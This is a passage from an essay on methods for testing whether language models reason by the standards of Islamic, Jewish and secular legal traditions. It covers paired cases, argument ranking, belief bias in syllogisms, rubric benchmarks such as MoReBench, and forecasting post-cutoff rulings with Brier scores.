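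Posner doubts that the models' consistency is an advantage. He thinks they have learned the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, but not what moves judges in practice, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. If he is right, the tester has to choose between scoring against official doctrine, which counts the judges' sensitivity to sympathy as a mistake, and scoring against what competent judges do, which counts the model's indifference to sympathy as a mistake.

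I doubt this problem is rare in religious law, where some facts that look like appeals to sympathy are openly part of the doctrine.

In Jewish dietary law, Rabbi Moses Isserles (d. 1572) allowed some disputed foods when forbidding them would cause the owner a heavy loss. A tester who treated the owner's finances as irrelevant would mark correct answers wrong.

### Details that should make no difference

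Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional stories in front of moral questions, some negative (such as a foul smell) and some positive (such as a pleasant picnic). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from a duty. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver, negative stories lowered the average probability that a model would choose the moral action by more than 30 per cent.

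That figure comes from one very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Neutral and positive stories also made it less likely to choose the moral action, so much of the drop seems to come from adding any text at all. Relative to neutral stories, the largest average drop for any model was about 10 per cent. GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, showed no significant shift when it judged other people's behaviour. A drop in probability also doesn't always change the model's answer. If the probability of the right answer falls from 95 to 65 per cent, it is still the most likely answer.

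Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two of them. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers changed the narrator's mood but not the action, and the smaller of their seven models shifted their ratings more than the larger ones.

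Large models can still be sensitive to wording, however. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models three simulated jobs, each ending in a yes-or-no decision. In one, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times. If a model is evenly split, chance alone moves a rate based on 100 runs by about five percentage points (the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). The paraphrases moved it much further. The largest gap between two paraphrases at the same stakes was 46 points for the steadiest model and 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another.

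Yet the same models mostly responded sensibly to the stakes. As the price of the upgrade rose from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96 per cent to 2 per cent. A model can therefore respond to a relevant fact and still change its answer when the question is merely paraphrased, so any report of results needs to list the two flip rates separately.

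Libert and colleagues also added versions in which one extra fact settles the dilemma. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, the legal team reports that the internal documents contain errors, and the customer says they would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on disclosing the details, as it had when disclosure was defensible. The 99-point gap is a worst case, and it comes from dilemmas with two defensible answers, where a model's rulings have more room to vary than on a settled question of sales law. But a tester who wrote only one version of the fish-in-the-bucket case could easily conclude that the model was responding to who owned the fish when it was responding to the wording.

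### Removing the right answer

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can keep the case the same and remove the correct option. CaseHOLD, a benchmark of American case law, uses passages in which a court cites an earlier case and summarises its holding, the point the earlier case decided. The benchmark hides the summary, and the model has to pick it out from five similarly worded candidates. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer.

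Six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those items. Most were cheap models running at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One of these, Perplexity's pplx-decider, scored 88.1 per cent on the original benchmark, close to the 88.2 per cent scored by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the right holding removed, pplx-decider wrongly picked a holding 57 per cent of the time and Gemini 38 per cent.

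This looks like models A and B, but most of the difference came from how readily each model answered "none". Gemini wrongly answered "none" in 4.2 per cent of the items that included the right holding, against 1.8 per cent for pplx-decider. When Demir lowered the probability at which pplx-decider answers "none", so that it made this mistake as often as Gemini, it recognised 58 per cent of the items with no right answer, against 62 per cent for Gemini. A test that removes the right option should therefore report both how often a model picks a wrong holding and how often it rejects the right one. Jev, the decision model that picked a wrong holding least often, also rejected the right one in 26 per cent of the items that had one.

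Memory helps on this test too, since a model that remembers the true holding can see that it is missing from the options. Demir found that the strongest models, given only a case's name and citation, picked its holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. Hiding the names and citations in the full passages lowered the models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they could also work from the passage. Removing the right option mainly tests whether a model will pick the closest remaining answer. That would be useful to know about a model giving Shāfiʿī rulings, for example, if the only options left came from other schools.

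### Giving the model the rule

A model that fails a paired case may not know the tradition's rule, or may know it and fail to apply it. The tester can find out which by stating the rule in the question: "A seller must own the goods and be able to hand them over." If the model then gets the pair right, it lacked the rule.

In *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in ethics. They separate predicting the moral judgments a population would make from answering a question under a given theory, with a justification that validly derives the judgment from the theory's principles. A model could do either without the other, and they found that existing benchmarks mostly test whether models can predict attitudes.

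In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tried a test of the neglected kind. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories and asked twelve models to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. In one example, the premises are that refusing a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing it is not irrational. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined how many of their claims were correct with how many of the correct claims they found.

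Much of the shortfall came from the format. Models listed several conclusions when the reference answer had one, or split a two-part claim into halves that the judge model failed to match. When Kierans and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A paragraph explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. With the instructions that suited it best, each of the five models in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

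Those best-case scores are somewhat inflated, because telling a model that an argument has three premises reveals part of the answer, and choosing each model's best result afterwards favors lucky runs. With the same instructions for every model, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. The judge model agreed only moderately with a human marker (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Paired cases are less affected by such problems because both halves of a pair use the same format, so a clumsy format tends to lower both scores and affects the difference between them less.

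Removing the source passage from the questions barely reduced the models' performance and often improved it. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these famous arguments, so a model can do well from memory even on a test that states the premises.

A tester can rule out remembered answers by inventing a tradition whose whole record fits on two pages. Suppose the founder of a lakeside village said, "Lend no boat after dusk." Two later teachers disagreed about the reason: Ansa held that the founder feared drownings, and Beru held that owners need their boats at dawn. When teachers disagree, the village follows whichever of them fished with the founder, and according to the record, Ansa did. The tester asks whether a villager may lend a cart after dusk. Lending a cart carries no risk of drowning, so by Ansa's reason the correct answer is yes. If the tester edits one sentence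 so that Beru was the founder's companion, the correct answer becomes no, because the owner may need the cart at dawn. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the boats, should not change the model's answer.

Some of the invented standards should contradict familiar ones. Real traditions often give earlier authorities more weight, so the tester might have the village follow its youngest teacher. A model that still sides with the eldest is applying a standard from elsewhere.

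Success on the invented tradition would show that a model can argue by standards it has just read, but not that it has learned Hanafi standards, which fill many volumes and which students learn partly by practice. The invented tradition is most informative alongside real paired cases. A model that passes the invented test and fails the real one can probably apply standards but doesn't know the Hanafi ones. A model that fails both may be unable to apply standards at all.

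### Are a model's stated reasons the ones that produced its answer?

In his lecture, Posner said of models that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". If a model gives the ruling first, it generates the explanation as a likely continuation of text that already contains the ruling, and nothing requires it to check which details led to the ruling. Reasoning that comes before the ruling can influence it, because the model predicts the ruling partly from that text, but the ruling can still depend on details that the reasoning never mentions.

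Sometimes a model's reasoning shows what influenced it. In the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B read a story about an untidy roommate before making a moral choice. It then reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, which could affect the decision. It seems to have been predicting what a person in that mood would do, when it should have been working out what was right.

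Paired cases allow a tester to check a model's stated reason without examining its internals. If the stated reason for ruling the sale void is that the fisherman hasn't caught the fish, the tester changes the case so that he has caught it and asks for a new ruling. Suppose model B's explanations of its 90 correct rulings cite the decisive fact in 85 cases. Its ruling flipped in only 27 of the 90 altered cases. In at least 58 cases (85 minus 27), then, its explanation cited the decisive fact but its ruling stayed the same when that fact changed.

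An unchanged ruling can still be correct, because a ruling may have more than one sufficient reason. Al-Marghīnānī also considers a man who sells a fish he has caught and released into an enclosure, where he could only get it back by fishing. He owns the fish, but the sale is still void because he can't readily hand it over. A model that called the sale void before the catch because the man didn't own the fish should call it void again for this new reason. If it repeats that he doesn't own the fish, its argument is wrong even though its ruling is correct.

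A changed ruling can also mislead, since the model may be reacting to the word "bucket", which rarely appears in discussions of uncaught fish. The tester can check by putting the fish in a basket instead, or by having the fisherman buy it from a neighbour who has already caught it. If the ruling changes for the bucket but not for the basket, the model was responding to the word rather than to the fact that the fisherman now owns a fish he can hand over.

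## Can a model tell a good argument from a bad one by the tradition's own criteria?

Paired cases show whether a model's ruling follows the decisive fact, but competent members of a tradition also judge each other's arguments, including arguments for rulings they reject. A tester can check for this skill by giving a model two arguments about the same question and asking which one the tradition's scholars would consider stronger. The best source of reference answers is the tradition's own record of arguments that its scholars have refuted, preferred or refused to consider.

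### Arguments that scholars have already judged

*Tarjīḥ*, a branch of Islamic legal theory, deals with which of two conflicting proofs outweighs the other. Jurists generally prefer an operative reason stated in a text to one inferred by a jurist. Many also prefer a report with more transmitters, but many Hanafis deny that the number matters. A test question on this point therefore has to name a school, or a model could be marked wrong for a good Shāfiʿī answer.

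The Talmud, a compilation of early rabbinic debate, has fixed terms for how an exchange ended. *Tiyuvta* marks a refutation that defeats a view, while *kashya* marks an unresolved difficulty that, on a common reading, doesn't. A tester could collect arguments with these labels, remove the labels and ask the model which views survived.

The Mishnah, the older law code on which the Talmud comments, has a short example in the tractate Yadayim. The Sadducees pointed out that an owner pays for damage done by his ox, although he has no duty to make the ox keep the commandments. He does have that duty for his slave, they argued, so surely he should pay for damage the slave does. The Pharisees replied that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. If masters had to pay, a slave with a grudge could set fire to a neighbour's crops to make his master pay for them.

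The Sadducees argued *a fortiori*, that what holds in the weaker case must hold in the stronger one. The Pharisees defeated the argument by finding a difference that the comparison ignored. Models have probably read this exchange, so the tester should write new arguments with the same flaw. One might be that if a shopkeeper must pay for damage done by his guard dog, which he can't instruct, he should certainly pay for damage done by his security guard, whom he can instruct. The Pharisees' reply works here too, but rabbis should check each new item because the tradition has no recorded verdict on it.

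### The oven of Akhnai

Some arguments fail because the tradition doesn't admit that kind of evidence. A well-known example is in the Talmud's tractate Bava Metzia (59b), where Rabbi Eliezer says an oven made of separate segments can't become ritually impure and the other sages say it can. In the translation in Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, Rabbi Eliezer gives every possible answer in support of his view and the sages accept none of them. He then calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and the tree moves a hundred cubits. The sages reply that one doesn't cite proof from a carob tree. They likewise reject a stream flowing backwards as proof.

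Finally a heavenly voice asks why they argue with Rabbi Eliezer, since the law agrees with him in every matter. Rabbi Joshua answers with a verse from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven". In Patheos' *Why God Never Argues with Rabbis*, the story ends with a later rabbi explaining that the Torah, once given at Sinai, itself says to follow the majority, and with God laughing and saying that his sons have defeated him.

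In this story God agrees with Rabbi Eliezer, and the sages still reject his argument, so a reader who knew only God's view would get the law wrong. But the story is probably in every large model's training data, so a tester would have to apply the principle to a new dispute. For example, one rabbi might defend a lenient ruling on an electric oven by pointing out that a power cut ended just as he spoke, while his opponent offers a weak analogy to a clay oven. The analogy is still the better argument, because it is a kind of argument that rabbis weigh.

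A tester could also apply the principle too broadly. Elsewhere the Talmud reports that a heavenly voice settled the long dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai in Hillel's favour, and that ruling stood. Medieval commentators noticed the conflict, and one of their solutions was that Hillel's school already had the majority. Rabbi Eliezer's story also doesn't help with ranking ordinary legal arguments, since it doesn't record what his were. The sages go on to ostracise him, with terrible results, and My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who reads the story as a warning that correct procedure does not excuse causing pain.

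### Separating the argument from the conclusion

In most recorded disputes, the better argument supports the ruling that the tradition accepted. If 90 per cent of a tester's pairs of arguments are like this, a model can score 90 per cent by always choosing the argument for the accepted ruling, without weighing any arguments. The tester can prevent this by making sound and unsound arguments each support accepted and rejected rulings equally often.

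Later Hanafi fatwas forbade even a little date *nabīdh*, and a test could pair arguments about this ruling in two ways. In a matching pair, the sound argument supports the accepted ruling. For example, one argument is that the drink should be forbidden because sinners gather over it to get drunk, and the other is that it should be allowed because dates are healthy. In a conflicting pair, the sound argument supports the rejected ruling. Here, one argument is that the drink should be forbidden because it is dark like wine, and the other is al-Ṭaḥāwī's, that the Prophet's words are ambiguous and that ʿUmar, who transmitted them, drank strong *nabīdh* himself. A Hanafi who follows the stricter fatwa can still see that al-Ṭaḥāwī's argument is much better than the one about colour.

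Suppose the tester writes 100 pairs of each kind and tries them on four models.

| Model | Matching pairs right, of 100 | Conflicting pairs right, of 100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only by the conclusion | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Sometimes judges by the conclusion | 95 | 60 | 77.5% |
| Weighs the arguments | 92 | 90 | 91% |

The first two models have the same overall score for different reasons, so the score on conflicting pairs is more informative. The gap between the scores on matching and conflicting pairs can also show how often a model goes by the conclusion. Suppose it does so in a share *c* of pairs and weighs the arguments in the rest, where it is right with probability *a*. It gets *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* of the matching pairs right and (1 − *c*)*a* of the conflicting pairs, so the difference is *c*. For the third model, *c* is 0.35 and *a* is 0.60/0.65,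 or about 0.92. This model is usually right when it weighs the arguments, but it goes by the conclusion in about a third of pairs. With only 100 pairs of each kind, the estimate of *c* could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

Conflicting pairs are hard to write because some traditions allow an argument to be rejected for its conclusion. In Islamic legal theory, an analogy that contradicts a clear text or a consensus is void for that reason alone, so no analogy in favour of drinking grape wine could be the better argument, however ingenious. Testers should take rejected rulings from disputes in which the tradition tolerated both sides, and tell the model to compare the arguments and ignore which ruling is correct.

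The tester also has to remove other clues. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models' performance on debate arguments varied with each argument's length and position in the debate. So the two arguments in a pair should be about equally long, and the model should see each pair in both orders. Eloquence is harder to control. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to measure how much an advocate's skill, as opposed to the merits of the case, affects whether a model agrees with a legal argument. A tester could adapt this by having a good writer polish the weaker argument in half of the pairs.

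### Do models call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion?

The clearest evidence comes from syllogisms, where logic determines the right answer. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

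In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used the crossed design to test ten open models of modest size. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, with both true and false conclusions. In one valid example, the premises are that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are cats. The table gives the percentage of syllogisms that two of the models classified correctly when answering directly and when reasoning step by step.

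| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When they answered directly, both models rejected about four in ten valid arguments whose conclusions were false. Reasoning before answering removed most of this effect, both in these two models and across all ten.

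Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the syllogisms the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid, which gave them a "direction" for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using statements the model called true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to a model's internal numbers changed its verdicts on validity. The more similar the two directions were in a model, the more the truth of a conclusion biased its verdicts without this intervention. In these models, judging an argument valid and believing its conclusion seem to be partly the same process.

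Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, compared 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, by as much as 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B. These gaps are weaker evidence of belief bias than they appear, because the set was badly unbalanced. Poddar and colleagues counted syllogisms about made-up things, such as "blargs" and "zimons", as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the agreeing group were invalid, against only 20 of the 78 in the conflicting group. A model that answered "invalid" every time would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, a gap of 52 points.

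Llama 3.2 3B rejected most syllogisms and recognised only 16 per cent of the valid ones. Gemma 3 27B accepted most syllogisms, and its gap was reversed, at −14 points. So the large gaps in the weaker models are poor evidence about belief. The results for the strongest models are easier to interpret because those models made hardly any mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 100 per cent of the agreeing group correctly and 99.2 per cent of the conflicting group.

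SemEval-2026 Task 11, an international competition, avoided the imbalance. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the 960 syllogisms were spread evenly over the four combinations, and that entrants earned a single score that rewarded accuracy and penalised any influence of belief. An analysis in one entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found that on a small sample this score can penalise an accurate system too heavily for a slight bias. Reporting the matching and conflicting scores separately avoids the problem.

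Strong models' success with syllogisms may not carry over to religious or legal arguments. A model can check a syllogism by following a procedure, but no such procedure ranks al-Ṭaḥāwī's argument above its rivals. A model that can't work out which argument is better may judge them by their conclusions instead, as the weaker models may have done with syllogisms. The same could happen when a model grades other models' explanations. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known biases of such judges as fallacy-oversight bias, in which the judge rewards a correct conclusion and overlooks the faulty reasoning behind it.

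### Does a model rank consistently?

If a model ranks arguments by a standard, its choices between pairs should usually be transitive, meaning that if it prefers argument A to B, and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity on moral wrongs rather than arguments, but the same method would work for arguments.

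The researchers took one-sentence descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They wrote six sets of the 21 possible pairs of principles, ranging from severe violations to mild ones. They showed each pair in both orders to five models and asked which act was worse. The models had to answer "1" or "2" immediately, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer. Five models, six sets and two orders give 60 groups of choices.

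In 36 of the 60 groups, the model's more probable choices formed a single ranking. If a model chose at random, its 21 choices would form a ranking only about once in 416 tries (7! rankings out of 2²¹ possible sets of choices). But only 8 groups followed a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be drawing on a mixture of several rankings. If a model always prefers A to B and B to C, then every ranking in the mixture puts A above C, so the model can't prefer A to C only half the time. Just 13 of the 60 groups stayed within the limits that such a mixture imposes.

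Reversing the order of the two descriptions disrupted the rankings most. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model's ranking changed, or it gained or lost a ranking altogether. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst with the descriptions in one order and second from last with them in the other. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all the sets and orders, four of the five models had tidy rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the model's rankings on individual sets. Averaging a model's preferences over many arguments could likewise make it seem to have a stable standard when it doesn't.

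These results come from models that could not reason before answering, and reasoning helped a great deal with syllogisms. The descriptions within a set also differed in severity, with physical harms always rated worse than disloyalty, and this difference alone could create some order.

A model can also rank arguments consistently without judging them well. If a tester always lists the arguments in the same order, a model that picks the first one will have a perfectly transitive ranking. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that training can reduce the effect of order without improving judgment. They trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels by having it argue and then judge pairs of its own arguments for quality. Its quality judgments resembled those of human raters. After training, it was more decisive and the order of the options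 affected it less, but reframing a question or hinting at the answer the user wanted could still sway it.

Inconsistency isn't always a fault. Suppose a jurist compares reports two at a time on the reliability of their transmitters, the clarity of their wording and their agreement with established practice, and prefers whichever report wins on more counts. If three reports rank A, B, C for transmitters, B, C, A for wording and C, A, B for practice, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two counts to one. A tester should expect transitivity only where the tradition says which criterion comes first.

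### Stating criteria and using them

A model may be able to list a tradition's criteria and still not apply them when it ranks arguments. The dispute over the benchmark of moral dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar re-examined is largely about this difference. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets.

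MoReBench was built to score the reasoning regardless of the conclusion, and Chiu and colleagues checked whether it did. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one course of action and another group did the same for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. With 30 dilemmas the check could have missed a gap of several points, but anyone who builds a ranking test for a religious tradition should run the same check. The experts' arguments also scored lower than most models' answers in Zhu and Lazar's tests, where 70 was typical. This doesn't show that the models are better philosophers, because the experts kept to about 500 words and longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. But it does mean that a score of 70 is not obviously poor.

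The main results grade the reasoning that models produce before they answer. This makes models hard to compare, because companies such as OpenAI and Google tend to release only a summary of that reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32 per cent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, the lowest share of any model Chiu and colleagues tested, but it came first of 13 models when Zhu and Lazar scored final answers. Its summaries probably left out much of what it had considered.

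A smaller part of the benchmark comes closer to testing a tradition's own standards. Each of its 150 examples requires the model to reason only within one of five named ethical theories, and experts wrote the criteria for each theory. Models averaged about 65 per cent on both Kantian ethics, which centres on duty, and utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on happiness. They averaged 58 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 per cent on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do better on the first two because academic writing discusses them more. A similar test for Hanafi and Shāfiʿī reasoning is easy to imagine, but a model could meet many of its criteria by mentioning the right concepts.

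Zhu and Lazar mainly object to the human rubrics. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44 per cent. The average score of the 13 models tested then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with each gaining between 17 and 21 points.

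This shows that wording strongly affects the scores, so the original 70 is weak evidence that models reason badly. It is less clear that 89 is evidence that they reason well. No philosopher decided which criteria broke the rule, and a rewritten criterion is often easier to meet. Where human and model criteria made nearly the same point, Zhu and Lazar found that the human version typically asked for more, for example that an answer explain how a consideration affects its overall reasoning. Without that demand, an answer can meet the criterion by only mentioning the consideration. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of early 2026, scored 90.2. It is more plausible that the revised criteria are too easy to tell the two models apart than that they reason about ethics almost equally well.

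The finding that leading models' own rubrics capture most of the human criteria has a similar weakness, since the rubrics of all four small models in that comparison captured more than 80 per cent too. A long list of sensible considerations will overlap with most rubrics, because almost every dilemma involves stakeholders, consequences and trade-offs. Scoring each model's rubric against the criteria for a different dilemma would be a useful control. If the rubrics still captured 60 per cent, much of the overlap would come from generic advice. Of the 5,748 criteria the models wrote that had no human counterpart, 2,559 were generic ones about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that rubrics of this kind can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning given for it.

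To test whether a model applies the criteria it can state, a tester can ask it to list the criteria by which, say, Shāfiʿī jurists weigh two conflicting analogies, then, in a separate conversation, give it conflicting pairs that those criteria decide. Suppose the model lists the rule that a stated operative reason outranks an inferred one, but in 40 of 100 pairs it prefers the inferred reason because it leads to the accepted ruling. If reminding it of the rule just before each pair reduces the 40 errors to 5, the main problem is that the model fails to retrieve the rule without a reminder. If the errors stay near 40, the model either can't recognise which reason is the stated one or gives the conclusion more weight than the rule.

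## Can a model foresee rulings made after its training data ends?

Paired cases and ranked arguments work only if testers can write questions the model hasn't read. A council or court that still issues rulings supplies such questions without any effort from the tester. A tester can ask the model to predict a decision made after its training cutoff, which researchers call a held-out ruling, and check the prediction against the actual decision. Some held-out rulings will be departure cases, which a model can't get right by copying the nearest precedent.

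### How to run the test

The tester needs a body that rules often and publishes its rulings with dates. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah issues numbered resolutions, and the Vatican's doctrinal office answers formal questions from bishops. The Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, which serves American Conservative Judaism, votes on responsa and can approve two that reach opposite conclusions, so a model would have to predict the vote on each.

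The tester should include every ruling issued after the cutoff, because famous cases tend to divide the members along familiar lines and so make a poor sample. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), a contest between the public and language models, grew out of an experiment in which The Economist asked models about headline cases.

Testers should give the model each question as the ruling body first received it, because a question rewritten after the ruling tends to include the ruling's distinctions. In 2021 the Vatican's doctrinal office said that the Church cannot bless same-sex unions. In December 2023 it issued *Fiducia supplicans*, which lets priests give informal blessings to same-sex couples and leaves the teaching on marriage unchanged. If a tester asks a model with a 2022 cutoff whether the office will allow "an informal blessing of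 the couple but not of the union", the question already contains the distinction on which the 2023 ruling depends.

The wording also affects whether *Fiducia supplicans* counts as a departure case, since the answer about unions stayed the same but the answer about couples changed. Scholars should settle such classifications before they see any forecasts. Models may not be able to classify rulings reliably. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which US Supreme Court decisions overrule which. The models struggled with older opinions, even though the test focused on cases with explicit overruling language.

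For each question, the tester records the ruling the model predicts, the probability it gives that ruling and its reasons. The precedent-matching baseline gives each question the ruling of the most similar earlier case. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, built something similar for American lawsuits. For each court filing, their program finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had ended before the new one began, and records how often the plaintiffs won. For a fatwa council with a few hundred past rulings, a scholar could pick the most similar one by hand.

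A comparison between a model and trained members of the tradition is fair only if both forecast the same rulings from the same documents by the same date. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting US Supreme Court decisions, can read commentary and change their forecasts until just before the Court rules, which most models in such comparisons can't do.

### Scoring a probability

A model that gives the right ruling a probability of 95 per cent deserves more credit than one that gives it 55 per cent. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes this into account. If the question is whether a council will ban something, the tester counts the outcome as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the outcome from the forecast probability of a ban, squares the difference and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A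 forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the council bans it and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If the real chance is 80 per cent, a forecast of 80 per cent has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100 per cent or hedging at 60 per cent gives a worse score of 0.20.

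### Two models that both score 82

Suppose a council issues 100 rulings after the model's training cutoff, each either permitting or forbidding something. It follows precedent in 80 of them and departs from it in the other 20.

| | Precedent-following rulings right, of 80 | Departure cases right, of 20 | Overall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent-matching baseline | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.16 |
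| Model C | 80 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 |
| Model D | 70 | 12 | 82% | 0.13 |

Model C is hardly better than the baseline. Model D correctly predicted 12 of the 20 departures, with ten false alarms. Picking the same number of cases, 22, at random would have caught only four or five. A believer who wanted routine guidance might still prefer model C, but model D's forecasts are much better evidence that a model can predict when the tradition's scholars will change course.

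The Brier scores in the table assume that each model's stated probabilities match how often its forecasts come true. Model C is right in 80 of the 98 cases where it predicts that the council will follow precedent, so those forecasts are assigned a probability of 82 per cent. Model D is right in 12 of the 22 cases where it predicts a departure, so those are assigned 55 per cent. Model D has the better Brier score, but by only about 0.02. The clearest report gives separate scores for rulings that follow precedent and rulings that depart from it, along with the number of false alarms.

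### How many rulings a tester needs

Suppose a precedent-matching baseline is known to be right 60 per cent of the time, and the tester wants to know whether a model that is really right 70 per cent of the time beats it. By convention, the test should wrongly report a difference no more than 5 per cent of the time, and should detect a real one 80 per cent of the time. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

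n = ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 181

The tester needs about 180 rulings. Comparing two models takes about 360 rulings per model if they answer different questions, and usually fewer if they answer the same ones. Measuring the same difference on departure cases alone would take 900 rulings if a fifth of them are departures. A council that issues 20 rulings a year would need nine years to produce 180 and 45 years to produce 900, and by then the model would no longer be in use.

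The formula also assumes that the rulings are independent, but a council's rulings come from the same members, often at the same meeting and under the same pressures. If one new member shifts the council on ten related questions, a forecaster who misses the shift gets all ten wrong, so the ten rulings provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

Testers could pool rulings from several councils, though the result would describe an average of bodies that may argue differently. They could also use the thousands of fatwas that muftis post online each year. Most of those answer routine questions, so the precedent-matching baseline would get nearly all of them right, and a better forecaster could score only slightly higher.

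### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

Researchers have tested this kind of prediction mainly on secular courts. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reviews attempts to predict US Supreme Court rulings. For the term that began in October 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The model used six facts about each case: which court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional claim. It predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, while the experts predicted 59 per cent. Combining the experts' predictions by vote raised their score to 66 per cent.

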